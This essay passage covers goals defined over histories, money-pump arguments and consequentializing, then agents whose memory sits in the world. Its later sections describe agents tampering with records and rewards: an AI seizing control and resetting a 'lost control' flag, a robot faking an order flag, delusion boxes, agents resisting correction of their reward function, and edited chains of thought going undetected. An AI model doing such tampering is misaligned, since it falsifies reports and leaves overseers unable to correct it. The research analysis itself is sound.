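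The bounded state takes less compute to process, but it still has too many possible values to enumerate. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a state of 8,000 tokens can take 10⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ values, so the model still depends on generalisation.

Deleting earlier text also restricts which objectives have a target set. A checker that looks only for the final answer can find it in the last chunk. If the objective is that every step of a 24,000-token proof is valid, the last chunk isn't enough unless it includes a reliable record of whether the earlier steps were valid. Crosswords pose a related problem because the solver has to remember all the words found so far. Larger models without Delethink training did about as well with deletions as without them on 7 × 7 crosswords, but deletions made them do worse on 14 × 14 crosswords.

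Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MEM1*, use a bounded state for an agent that answers questions by searching for information. After each search, the agent rewrites a short summary of what it knows and what it plans to do, and the program deletes the older material. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two questions at a time and tested it on up to 16 at once.

With 16 questions, it used at most about 1,040 tokens at a time, 27.1% of the peak for a 14-billion-parameter model with the full text. Its score was 3.5 times as high, but both models did badly, with 1.97 and 0.57 exact answers out of 16. The larger model had managed 1.55 out of 8, so much of the difference comes from its decline on the longer task. With two questions, the larger model was slightly ahead.

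*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains programming agents to summarise their own work. When the text approaches a limit of 80,000 tokens, the agent writes a summary and continues from that summary and its last two turns. It can do this up to three times. Training treats the summary's tokens as actions and rewards them, along with the agent's other actions, when the agent completes the task, so the agent learns what to keep in a summary. The table shows success rates for a model with 106 billion parameters on two sets of programming tasks.

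| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None, but with summaries | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Full text of up to 160,000 tokens | 64.0% | 22.1% |
| With summaries, but no learning from the summary tokens | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| With summaries and learning from them | 66.4% | 26.2% |

The last two rows differ on SWE-bench by no more than the variation between test runs, but the difference on Terminal-Bench is clearer. In a separate test with a smaller agent, changing only the model that wrote the summaries raised the success rate from 49.0% to 55.5%.

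Other methods differ in what they reward a summary for. *CoMem* (2026) trains a separate model to write summaries that lead the agent to choose the same actions as it would with the full text. *SUMONE* (2026) hides parts of the old text and rewards a summary if another model can use it to reconstruct the hidden parts. CoMem's aim is closer to the rule for the smallest memory, which separates two histories only if the difference can matter later. A summary good enough to reconstruct the old text may also keep details that don't affect any future decision.

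Yuan and Xie object that a short summary isn't automatically a proper state, because training for task success doesn't guarantee that two histories with the same summary have the same possible futures. For example, if the summary omits a repair the agent has already tried, the agent may try it again.

### What the text doesn't record

A language model's text so far contains everything relevant only if the model doesn't interact with anything outside that text. Models increasingly act on outside systems such as websites and databases, which the text may not fully describe. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) therefore describes such agents with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

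Suppose a model has to buy exactly one train ticket. It confirms the purchase, and the booking site returns a timeout error. The text is the same whether or not the order went through, so no set of texts separates success from failure. The target set must consist of pairs of a text and a state of the booking system, and the model has only a belief about which pair is the actual one. It can improve that belief by checking its list of orders.

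Missing information also makes it harder to assign credit. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang proves that a record of texts, actions and scores may not even show whether an action helps or hurts. For example, suppose an operator restarts a server when a warning light is on and waits when it is off. The light is on half the time, the log doesn't mention it, and every run succeeds. The log is compatible with two worlds:

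- Restarting always works, and waiting works only when the light is off.
- Waiting always works, and restarting works only when the light is on.

In the first world, always restarting would succeed 50 percentage points more often than always waiting, and in the second it would succeed 50 points less often. A model that reads only the log can't distinguish the two worlds, however many runs the log contains.

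Trying both actions would answer the question, if the choice doesn't depend on the light. Zhang shows that the comparison is unbiased if the experimenter restores the same starting state before each action and keeps everything afterwards the same. The experimenter has to restore the server as well as the text, which is possible with a saved copy of a test server but usually not with a live booking site.

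## The diner who keeps paying to swap pizzas: with full histories, any behaviour reaches a goal

A language model can fail an essay assignment if a teacher decides which essays are acceptable before it writes one, but not if someone picks the acceptable texts after seeing how it writes. Every augmentation that stores the full history makes it possible to choose the target set in this second way. The example of a diner in a restaurant shows why this is a problem.

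### The slice that comes back

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to get a mushroom slice and pays one cent to get pineapple instead. The waiter then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and then the onion for mushroom, both for free, and the diner accepts each time. The diner now has the original mushroom slice and one cent less.

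The essay calls this a *dominated strategy* because keeping the first slice does strictly better. Gustafsson (2022) gives the general form in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A starts with A, trades it for C, trades C for B, and then pays a small sum to get A back. The other party can then start again. A diner who pays a cent for every swap loses three cents each round, or three dollars over a hundred rounds.

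Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, points out that this criticism assumes the diner cares which pizza they end up eating. If the diner has no interest in pizza but enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, paying for swaps is a cheap and skilful way to get what they want.

After one round of swaps, the diner who swaps for amusement and the diner with circular tastes each have a mushroom slice and three cents less. So does a third diner, who kept the first slice and dropped three cents down a drain. No set of world states distinguishes swapping from dropping the coins, but a set of histories does, so adding the history to the state gives the amused diner a proper target set. It also means an observer can always excuse the diner with circular tastes by supposing that the swapping was the goal.

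Yudkowsky's essay allows for this. In another of its examples, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange, makes three trades and ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. This is a loss if she values apples and doesn't care which ones she has. But the essay acknowledges that someone may prefer particular apples, and then the five she ends up with could be worth more to her than the original eight.

### A target set for any policy

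In 2018, the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued more generally that if a utility function can depend on the whole history, every behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly argues that whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that rates exactly the resulting history above all others.

The same holds for target sets. Take an MDP with finitely many states and actions and a limit on the length of a run. For any policy π, let the target set contain every complete history that π can produce:

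> G(π) = all complete histories s₀a₀s₁…sₙ in which π(aₜ | hₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) > 0 at every step t.

Then π reaches G(π) with probability 1. Every run ends in a complete history. If a complete history lies outside G(π), at least one of these factors is zero, so π produces that history with probability 0. There are only finitely many such histories, so their total probability is also 0.

Shah's own construction gives the agent one point for each step on which it does what its policy prescribes. If runs can end at different times, this needs a small change. Suppose a diner's policy is to leave at the first step but, if still there at the second, to swap a slice and then leave at the third. Following the policy earns one point. Disobeying at the first step and obeying at the next two earns two, so the policy doesn't maximise the utility function built from it. Awarding no more points after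 the first deviation fixes this. The target set doesn't have this problem because each run is assessed only once, at the end.

How restrictive G(π) is depends on the policy. If π is deterministic, any policy that might act differently in a situation that can arise has some chance of missing G(π), so the target set restates the behaviour. If π gives every action some chance at every step, G(π) contains every complete history the world allows, so every policy reaches it. An agent that tosses a fair coin therefore has the same target set as one whose coin lands heads 99% of the time.

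The statement "the agent reaches its goal states" thus rules out no behaviour if we choose the goal states afterwards, but it still rules out a great deal if we fix them first. On the toy keyboard, 127,248 of the 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible ten-step runs contain the tune C–D–E, so saying that a player plays the tune rules out about 88% of runs.

Choosing the target set after the run also distorts measures of how well an agent does. *The ground of optimization* compares its own definition with an earlier one by Yudkowsky, which is based on how unlikely a result at least as good would be to arise spontaneously. Random key presses produce the tune in 12% of runs, but any particular run only once in 1,048,576. By Yudkowsky's definition, someone who presses keys at random would therefore score far higher on a target made from their own run than a practised player would on the tune.

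### Flint's conditions on a tree of histories

Flint's conditions (a small target, a broad basin and recovery from disturbances) are hard to meet together in a full-history state space, which is shaped like a tree. Each history extends exactly one shorter history by one step, so no history occurs twice.

An agent therefore can't return to a state or maintain one. If Flint's builders take down a wall and put it back, the house is the same as before, but their state in the tree has changed from "wall up" to "wall up, wall down, wall up". They can only move on to a new history that someone counts as equally good.

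Flint's square-root program shows how this affects recovery from disturbances. In the published code, the first three guesses are 1, 1.004 and about 1.008. If someone overwrites the third guess with 1.2, the next is about 1.203, and the program recovers as before. But if the target is the original list of guesses, the run fails permanently when the number is overwritten. The run succeeds if the target is every list that ends close enough to the root, but only because someone put the disturbed lists into the target set beforehand. They chose those lists by checking that the last number was close to the root, which is the old target in the world.

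The distance to the target is the number of steps left if the history so far is the beginning of a target history. Otherwise it is infinite, because no later step can change what has already happened. By contrast, the coffee robot could reach its goal from every unfinished pair in its product. The table compares three targets on the keyboard, which has 349,525 unfinished histories when runs last ten steps.

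| Target | Target histories | Unfinished histories that can still reach it |
|---|---|---|
| One particular run | 1 | 10 (0.003%) |
| Any run containing C–D–E | 127,248 | 89,999 (26%) |
| Any run ending with no key down | 262,144 | 349,525 (100%) |

When the target is a single run, the basin is a single line of ten histories, and one wrong key puts the player outside it. The tune has a broader basin because a player who makes a mistake can start again until the steps run out. The last target has the broadest basin, and it is equivalent to the single world state "no key down", written out as 262,144 histories.

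A designer can make G(π) robust to disturbances by adding every history in which the agent followed π, whatever happened around it. A diner who keeps swapping then succeeds no matter what the waiter brings. But this larger set contains a separate history for every possible pattern of disturbances, and those histories can end in very different world states, so it isn't a small target in Flint's sense.

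### The same move in moral philosophy

Moral philosophers have argued about a similar enlargement of outcomes for decades. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, distinguishes a *culmination outcome*, which is only what happens in the end, from a *comprehensive outcome*, which includes the process that led there. In one of the paper's examples, a guest at a garden party would be delighted to be assigned the most comfortable chair by the host, but won't rush to take it. The guest would end up in the same chair either way, so only the comprehensive outcomes differ. Sen argues that maximising can accommodate such a guest if we give up some of the regularities that standard models of rational choice assume.

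Consequentialism holds that whether an act is right depends on how its outcome ranks against those of the alternatives. To *consequentialize* a rival theory is to find a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts. If the rival forbids breaking promises, the ranking counts a broken promise as a bad feature of the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a general recipe, the "Footian Procedure", which ranks the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden alternative. The construction of G(π) is very similar, but it uses a policy instead of moral verdicts.

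Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that every plausible moral theory can take this form, and James Dreier defends the same claim. Some theories require more than a richer description of outcomes. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own, and common sense forbids him to do so. A ranking shared by everyone would count two broken promises as worse than one, other things being equal. The usual solution is to give each person their own ranking, so that Abe's ranking can give more weight to his own broken promise.

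Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, replies that some theories resist the recipe. Brown already treats an outcome as a whole possible world, so including more of the history doesn't help. A moral theory picks out the permitted options for every agent and every finite set of worlds the agent might choose from. Consequentialism then says that one complete ranking of worlds exists whose top-ranked options are always exactly the permitted ones. Brown proves that this is equivalent to three conditions:

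- *Agent neutrality*: two agents with the same options have the same permissions.
- *No moral dilemmas*: at least one option is always permitted.
- *Dominance*: if x is permitted and y forbidden in one situation, y is forbidden in every situation where x is available.

Abe's case breaks the first condition. A theory with absolute prohibitions breaks the second if an agent can't avoid violating one of them. *Satisficing*, which permits an option that is good enough, breaks the third. In Brown's example, an option is permitted if it has at least 80% of the well-being of every alternative.

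| World | Well-being | Options w₁, w₂, w₃ | Options w₁, w₂, w₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 100 | permitted | permitted |
| w₂ | 80 | forbidden | permitted |
| w₃ | 120 | permitted | not available |
| w₄ | 60 | not available | forbidden |

The threshold is 96 in the first situation and 80 in the second. No single ranking fits both situations, because it would have to place w₁ above w₂ in one and level with it in the other.

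Defenders of the recipe could make the ranking depend on the agent or on the available options. Brown answers that many different rankings would then fit the same verdicts, so there would no longer be a single "good" for everyone to maximise. For dilemmas, Martin Peterson proposes a circular ranking like the pizza diner's, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so that every option loses to another. Dreier considers theories with such dilemmas implausible. Paul Hurley goes further than Brown in *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022), arguing that the strategy fails even for standard Aristotelian and Kantian ethics if the result has to be a substantive form of consequentialism.

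Brown's theorem is consistent with the proof for G(π). Its first and third conditions compare situations that share options, and these comparisons never apply to a policy, because it makes one choice after each history and no history repeats. If the diner's history includes the menu, choosing a mushroom slice over onion and choosing one over pineapple are different outcomes. Brown similarly concedes that if we consider only choices people could really face, two agents might never have the same worlds to choose from, and agent neutrality would then constrain nothing.

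The recipe also works in reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can "Kantianize" utilitarianism by stipulating that an act shows proper respect for humanity exactly when it maximises pleasure minus pain. So being able to write a theory as a ranking is weak evidence that outcomes are what matters in it. Some philosophers consider such counterpart theories gimmicks, but people who use them only for a practical purpose, such as applying decision theory to moral rules under uncertainty, can accept that description.

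### Which differences count

The philosopher John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) discusses a man called Maurice. He chooses visiting Rome over mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and staying at home over visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home, because staying would be cowardly. His choices go in a circle, like the diner's.

The circle disappears if we treat staying at home as two outcomes, depending on the alternative. Maurice can then consistently rank his options, from best to worst: staying at home when he could have gone to Rome, going to Rome, going mountaineering, and staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering. But if we may split outcomes this way whenever a circle appears, the consistency requirement no longer rules anything out. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*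 criticises attempts to save the requirement by splitting outcomes.

Broome responds by treating two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice is plausibly such a difference, so Maurice may still count his two versions of home as different outcomes. But the diner can't explain away circular tastes by claiming that mushroom at 7:05 is a different dish from mushroom at 7:01, since the serving time plausibly doesn't make it rational to prefer either one.

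This restores content, but it requires judging whether a reason is good, such as whether the pleasure of sending a waiter back and forth justifies paying three cents. The mathematics doesn't supply that judgement. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* argues that standard decision theory assumes the description of a problem includes everything relevant to the agent. On that view, if the trouble caused to the waiter matters to the diner, it belongs in the description, and the theory gives no further grounds for objecting to the swaps.

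Engineers make the same kind of judgement when they choose what the automaton reads. The coffee robot's labelling function did not record how often the robot turned round in the corridor, so no target set built on those labels could reward turning round.

### Limits on memory and description

One way to make claims about goals informative again, without judging the agent's reasons, is to limit the memory. Suppose a player has four keys and three memory symbols, and chooses the next key and symbol using only the current ones. There are 12 pairs of key and symbol, with at most 12 choices for each, so there are at most 12¹², or about 8.9 trillion, rules. Each rule produces one run from a given start. There are about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ runs of 100 steps, so the limit excludes nearly all of them. An unrestricted policy may need a table with about 5 × 10⁵⁹ entries, which is more than the number of atoms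 in the Earth.

But a limit on memory doesn't exclude the diner, who needs no memory to follow the rule "Whatever slice you have, swap it for the next one." A robot that twitches in the same way forever needs no memory either. The limit excludes complicated behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is aimed at a goal.

Requiring a short description of the target has a similar effect. Writing down an arbitrary ten-step run takes 20 bits, two for each key. Only 1,023 descriptions are shorter than ten bits, so fewer than one run in a thousand can have one. The language has to be fixed in advance, since one invented afterwards could have a one-letter word for any run. The description "keep swapping" is short in any reasonable language.

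### One target for many starts

A stronger test is to keep the target fixed while the circumstances change. A target that specifies a single run exactly rules out all but one of the 2²⁰ possibilities, but it takes 20 bits to state, so it is no shorter than a record of the run.

With many runs, a fixed target can save more bits than it takes to describe. The chance that 100 random runs all contain C–D–E is less than 1 in 10⁹¹. If all 100 do, knowing this shortens the 2,000-bit description of the whole list by about 304 bits. Describing the target takes only six bits to name the three keys, plus a few to say "contains". Targets made from the individual runs would still take 20 bits per run to describe and save only 20.

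Flint's broad basin is the same requirement in physical terms. We learn more from a coffee robot that succeeds from any cell in the corridor, and after someone has pushed it, than from a single successful walk. The circling diner fails this test if the target is a slice. After one complete round, the diner has whichever slice they started with, whether mushroom, pineapple or onion, so the swapping doesn't bring different starting points any closer together.

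We could tell the two diners apart by changing the restaurant. Suppose all the slices lie on the table, so a swap takes no walking. The diner who wanted to make the waiter run would stop paying, while the one with circular tastes would carry on. They behaved identically in the first restaurant, so we can distinguish them only by checking whether the same supposed goal explains a diner's behaviour in both places.

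*The ground of optimization* suggests a further test, *retargetability*. A system passes if a microscopic change can give it a new target while it keeps working as well as before. Changing a few memory registers can make a robot carry a vase to a different place, but no such change makes a ball roll to a different part of a valley. The ball passes the test of many starts because it has a broad basin and a small target, yet it has nothing like a stored goal. A tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require changing the genetic code in all its cells at once.

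### Goals as an extra assumption

Preferences over final states are a special case of preferences over whole trajectories, in which two routes to the same state always count equally. An agent can be consistent without meeting this condition, and goal-directed behaviour, in Flint's sense, requires more still.

Some objectives belong in the general case because they depend on how the final state is reached. Byrnes contrasts "people will remain in control" of an AI system with "people will end up in control". A plan that disempowers people and restores their power much later satisfies the second and violates the first, though it may end in the same state as a plan that keeps them in control throughout. Byrnes proposes that an AI could weigh a preference of this kind together with ordinary preferences about the future, so it need not care only about outcomes.

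Whether a particular agent cares about outcomes is a separate question. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between consistent preferences and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah's conclusion. Both arguments must rest on more than the existence of a utility function, because the twitching robot has one too.

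Training is the most direct source of such an assumption. If a training process scores only the final slice and the money left, each round of swaps costs three cents and earns nothing, so training pushes the agent to stop circling. The amused diner's utility function over histories would still be mathematically possible, but training would not encourage it. This holds only to the extent that the score depends on results. If the trainer also scores individual steps, as some trainers of language models do, an agent can learn to care about the steps themselves.

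## A logbook the agent can write in: when the memory is part of the world

In every augmentation so far, the memory has been part of the designer's model and has changed only by the designer's rule. A real robot has to store its memory somewhere, such as on a chip, in a file or on a slip of paper. This makes the memory an object in the world, which the robot may be able to change.

Steven Byrnes, who also came up with the example of the amused pizza diner, discussed this problem with readers online while debating *corrigibility*, the property of an AI system that lets people switch it off or change its goals. Byrnes had argued that a preference for people to remain in control can't be a preference about future states alone. One reader objected that states contain records. If a world has a logbook that lists every event as it happens, a preference about the course of events can be a preference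 about what the logbook contains much later.

Byrnes replied with two limiting cases. If the AI can alter the logbook, it will do so, like any agent that pursues a future state by whatever means work. If nobody can ever alter the logbook, the AI in effect has preferences about histories, and the logbook is only an implementation detail.

### Remaining in control and ending up in control

A single flag for "people have lost control at some point" is enough to distinguish a plan that keeps people in control from one that gives control back later, so state augmentation adds very little to the size of the state here. Keeping the flag correct is harder, because the loss of control that it should record also exposes it to tampering. An AI that has taken control of everything else has probably taken control of the flag too. If it gives control back after eight years, it could have reset the flag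 at any time in those years.

### The logbook in the atoms

As Ngo pointed out, reversible laws of physics would let the exact state of the universe determine its past. That state would then be a logbook that an AI couldn't falsify. Two different histories couldn't end in exactly the same state, so an AI that tried to cover its tracks would leave traces of the cover-up. Any ranking of histories up to midnight on 1 January 2050 would therefore also be a ranking of exact states at that moment.

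Byrnes accepts this but considers it an irrelevant technicality. If an AI prefers to tell the truth at every moment, the matching preference about the final state concerns the positions of individual atoms and is hopelessly complicated. The AI also wouldn't behave like an agent that steers towards a particular future. This seems right. The target set restates the original objective about histories in terms of atoms, and the only practical way to tell whether an arrangement of atoms belongs to it is to work out the arrangement's past and check that for lies.

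Records that people can read are less secure. *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* (2020) argues that fossils and similar traces are reliable evidence only because the universe began in a state of very low entropy. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021) studies a simple reversible model in which two systems depend on each other only if they interacted earlier or were already dependent at the start. By the same reasoning, a receipt is evidence of a visit to the order desk only if nothing else could have printed it.

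### A switch in cell 4

The coffee robot's corridor example shows how a writable record affects a target set. The robot again starts in cell 3, and its target is to be in the office (cell 5) with the "order taken" flag set.

If the flag's switch is in cell 4, the robot can set the flag there in one step. It moves right, sets the flag and moves right again, reaching the target in three steps instead of six even though nobody has ordered coffee. The table gives the number of steps to the target from each cell when the flag is not yet set.

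| Route | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By way of the desk | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| By way of the switch | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Even in cell 2, right next to the desk, the robot does better to turn round and use the switch.

If the robot moves reliably and only its probability of success counts, the honest and cheating routes tie at 100%, and only a preference for short routes favours cheating. If one move in ten goes the wrong way, cheating can also be safer. The best honest plan then succeeds with probability 81/82, while a robot that heads for cell 4 and sets the flag before moving on always reaches the target. That robot takes a real order in only one run in 82, when it slips all the way back to the desk.

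To state the general condition, let mₜ be the memory at step t, L the labelling function and δ the automaton's update rule. The augmented target is sure to match the original objective if

> mₜ₊₁ = δ(mₜ, L(sₜ₊₁))

at every step of every possible run. The memory then always agrees with the history. If anything else can change the memory, the match survives only if those changes never affect the verdict. The switch breaks the condition, because it changes "no order" to "order taken" in a cell where δ leaves the memory alone.

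The corridor with the switch is still an MDP with a valid target set, but the target now represents a different objective, "visit the desk or press the switch, then enter the office". The designer could restore the original objective by adding a second flag to the model that records whether the robot has really been to the desk, and defining the target by that flag. But the robot can read only the flag in the world, so it has to form a belief about the second flag, as the tiger agent did about the doors.

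### Which false memories an agent can detect

So far the robot has changed its own record. Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), consider what happens if the environment changes an agent's record instead. Their agents have unlimited computing power, but at each step the environment supplies their entire memory, which may be false. A memory is *true* if it contains one action and one observation for every step so far, and each memory extends the previous one without changing it.

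An agent that follows a fixed rule can prove that some memories are false. If its memory contains an action that the rule would never have chosen, someone has altered the record. For example, the honest coffee robot always moves left until it has an order, so a memory of deliberately moving right from cell 3 without an order must be a forgery.

A careful forger avoids such mistakes. Suppose someone gives the robot in cell 3 a false memory of walking to the desk, taking an order and walking back. The robot would have chosen these actions itself, so it finds nothing wrong and carries unwanted coffee to the office. A reliable watch would let it detect the forgery, because the memory contains four steps and the watch shows none. But if the forger first holds the robot still for four steps, the watch matches the memory.

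Orseau and Ring prove that an agent without a watch can be repeatedly wrong about its past. Their environment lets the memory grow by N steps, cuts off the last N/2, changes the last observation that remains, and then repeats the process. With N = 10, after 1,000 steps the agent remembers about 500, and the environment has altered its memory 100 times. At every point the remembered actions fit the agent's rule. An interrogator could use this method to ask a question, note the answer, erase the exchange and try a different question.

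For agents with a reliable watch, Orseau and Ring give arguments rather than full proofs. They argue that an agent rewarded for correct predictions is easy to fool. In a world that always shows 0, or one that always shows 1, its behaviour eventually becomes simple enough for a program to predict. An environment can then switch the agent back and forth between two complete false pasts of the right length. An ordinary reward-seeking agent has the same weakness in worlds where it stops exploring.

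A knowledge-seeking agent, which chooses actions that rule out as many possible worlds as it can, should be harder to deceive. Orseau and Ring argue that no environment can predict its actions indefinitely, so the environment can make only finitely many undetected changes. They add that the argument is incomplete because they haven't excluded forgeries made by systematically transforming the true history.

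### Why it can help to act at random

Orseau and Ring also construct a world in which every deterministic agent does as badly as possible. In the first two steps, the environment gives the agent the same memory and no reward. From the third step on, the agent gets that memory again and no reward if it repeats its second action. Otherwise, it gets a reward of 1.

A deterministic agent has the same memory at step 3 as at step 2, so it chooses the same action. The environment then resets its memory again, and the agent earns nothing forever. An agent that chooses uniformly among |A| actions avoids the repeated action with probability 1 − 1/|A|. That is also its average reward, which comes to 1/2 with two actions and 3/4 with four. (The paper gives 1/|A|, which is correct only for two actions, but the theorem holds either way.)

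The coffee robot without memory also did better by tossing a coin than by following any fixed rule.

An agent that acts at random, though, giving every action some chance, can't use the test for forged memories, because the test depends on actions that the agent would never have chosen. Orseau and Ring leave open how such an agent could check its past.

Language models face this problem in practice, because their memory is the text so far and a program can edit it. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, tested 19 open-weight models by replacing every "the" with an unrelated word while the model was writing its answer. In all 19, the tokens after a replacement became less predictable to the model on average. Models remarked that a word was out of place in 1% to 46% of their answers, depending on the model. They stated that a word had been replaced in fewer than 0.1% of answers, and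 in some they explained the word as their own typo or joke.

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, edited the written reasoning of four open models. Although they warned the models that this might have happened, accuracy was mostly only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. In many tests, the models couldn't reliably tell that half of their reasoning was missing. They were also no better at judging their own reasoning than another model's, which suggests the models look for odd passages instead of checking whether they would have written the text. Neither study could include the strongest commercial models, which may do better.

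### Agents that choose what they observe

An agent can also satisfy an objective about its history without touching its memory, by faking the observations its memory records. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) calls a device for doing this a *delusion box*, and argues that agents seeking reward, correct predictions or a goal would use it. A knowledge-seeking agent wouldn't use it consistently, because fake observations teach it nothing about the world.

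The goal-seeking agent is the most relevant here, since its goal is a condition on its whole sequence of observations. Its memory can record every observation accurately and still be worthless as evidence about the world. In Ring and Orseau's model, each step of delay halves the value of success. If faking success takes three steps and real success takes six, the agent prefers the fake once it thinks the probability that the box works is above 1/8, because (1/8) × 2⁻³ = 2⁻⁶.

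In a third paper, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring put the agent's program into the environment along with its memory. No agent can then match every other agent in all worlds, because for each agent there is a world that rewards all the others and gives it nothing. More recent papers also study agents embedded in their environments. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from the fact that AIXI, a standard theoretical model of an ideally intelligent agent, assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) models an agent as a finite part of the environment's own state.

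### Rewards that depend on a writable record

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes changing the reward function from changing the information it receives. The coffee robot would change its reward function if it rewrote its program to reward every arrival at the office. Pressing the switch in cell 4 instead changes the information that the function receives.

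An agent has less reason to change its reward function if it judges futures by the function it has now. A robot that values coffee only if someone ordered it gains nothing, by that standard, from coming to value any coffee. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a 2016 result by Everitt and others that self-modification is harmless exactly when the agent judges futures this way. In a later analysis, Everitt and colleagues add assumptions, such as that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. They also find that such an agent may try to stop people from correcting its reward function, unless its designers make it ignore how a change would affect its later behaviour.

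This doesn't help with the switch. The robot's current reward function already rewards entering the office with the flag set, so cheating scores well under that function too.

Everitt and colleagues discuss two solutions for false inputs. One is to let the reward depend on the whole history of actions and observations. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, and the reward function gives reward only for following that policy, the agent gains nothing by tampering. This is the target set G(π) again. They concede that it is of little practical use, since a designer who knows the policy can program it directly.

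The other solution is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world. In one example, an agent is rewarded for the diamonds it sees in a goal area, but it can stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera. If the reward depends on its beliefs instead, an agent that knows it put the pictures there earns nothing, because its belief about the real diamonds hasn't changed. This requires a reward function that interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and observations that sometimes reveal real progress. The agent must also have no incentive to change the model that produces its beliefs.

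Access to the record can do harm even when cheating isn't the best plan. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) trained agents to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Each agent had three "needs", numbers between 0 and 1 that grew over time. They fell when the agent saw something new, picked up an object or opened a door, and a fall in the sum of their squares earned a reward. As with the partial credit from the coffee robot's automaton, these rewards largely cancel over a run. All needs start at 0.5, so an agent can never earn more than 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 this way.

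Metoyer then added an action that sets all three needs to zero. The number of training runs that produced an agent that solved the task fell from 71 of 80 to 2, and in a second task it fell from 20 of 20 to none. Solving the task was still the better plan, because on every layout tested, some solution was worth at least 1.46, about twice the most an agent could get without reaching the goal.

The agents didn't learn to exploit the reset effectively either. Their choices stayed close to random, and in some settings they used the reset less often than they would have by chance. The unearned reward seems to have stopped them from learning the task at all. In the setting where Metoyer tried a penalty for each reset, all 20 runs succeeded with a penalty of 0.1, but only 3 succeeded with a penalty of 0.01.

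In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), Metoyer used a reward that a search program had selected because agents learned well with it. Average success during training still fell from 83% to 14% when the reset became available. The search had never included a reset, so it had not selected against rewards that depend on a writable memory.

Such changes can also build up. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that when an agent improves its own software in rounds, later versions inherit any earlier tampering.

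### Useful traces

Keeping part of the memory in the world also helps, because it can remove the need for a separate flag. If the desk puts a receipt in the coffee robot's tray, the world state already shows that the robot has taken an order.

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, define an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees the agent made some other observation earlier. Their example is a reader who folds the corner of a page to mark their place. They prove that at least one observation can be removed from a history containing an artifact without losing any information about what comes next.

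They tested the idea on a 13 × 13 grid in which an agent had to find a goal. Each cell had a faint random pattern, and the agent saw only its own cell and the eight around it. In one version, a line showed the shortest path from start to goal. In another, the agent left a trail that gradually faded. The table shows how many times a simple learning agent reached the goal, averaged over 30 training runs per setting. The agent's capacity is its number of adjustable weights per action.

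| Weights per action | No path | Shortest path shown | Agent's own trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 8,085 |

An agent with 16 weights reached the goal more than three times as often when the shortest path was visible as an agent with 64 weights and no path. This is the most striking comparison, but it is weak evidence about memory, because the line shows the agent where to go and contains no information about its past. The trail is the fairer test, and its effect is smaller. An agent with 256 weights and a trail did better than one with 400 weights and no trail, and the trail raised the score of agents with 256 weights by about 11%. "Memory" here also means the capacity to store a learned policy, not a record of events.

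Artifacts need the same protection as the coffee robot's flag. A folded corner guarantees that the reader stopped at that page only if nobody else folds corners. Martin and colleagues build a comparison world without artifacts by adding a small chance that the trace is misleading.

### Keeping the record honest

The simplest remedy is to put the record out of the robot's reach. The desk could keep its own list of orders, which the robot can read but not change. This is probably enough for a coffee robot. But Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences.

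An imperfect lock can still help by making cheating slower than honest work. If the robot needs five steps to set the flag, cheating from cell 3 takes seven steps and the honest route takes six. But if someone pushes the robot into cell 4, cheating takes six steps and the honest route takes seven. Setting the flag must take at least seven steps for the honest route to be shorter from every cell. An agent that maximizes only its probability of success would ignore the delay.

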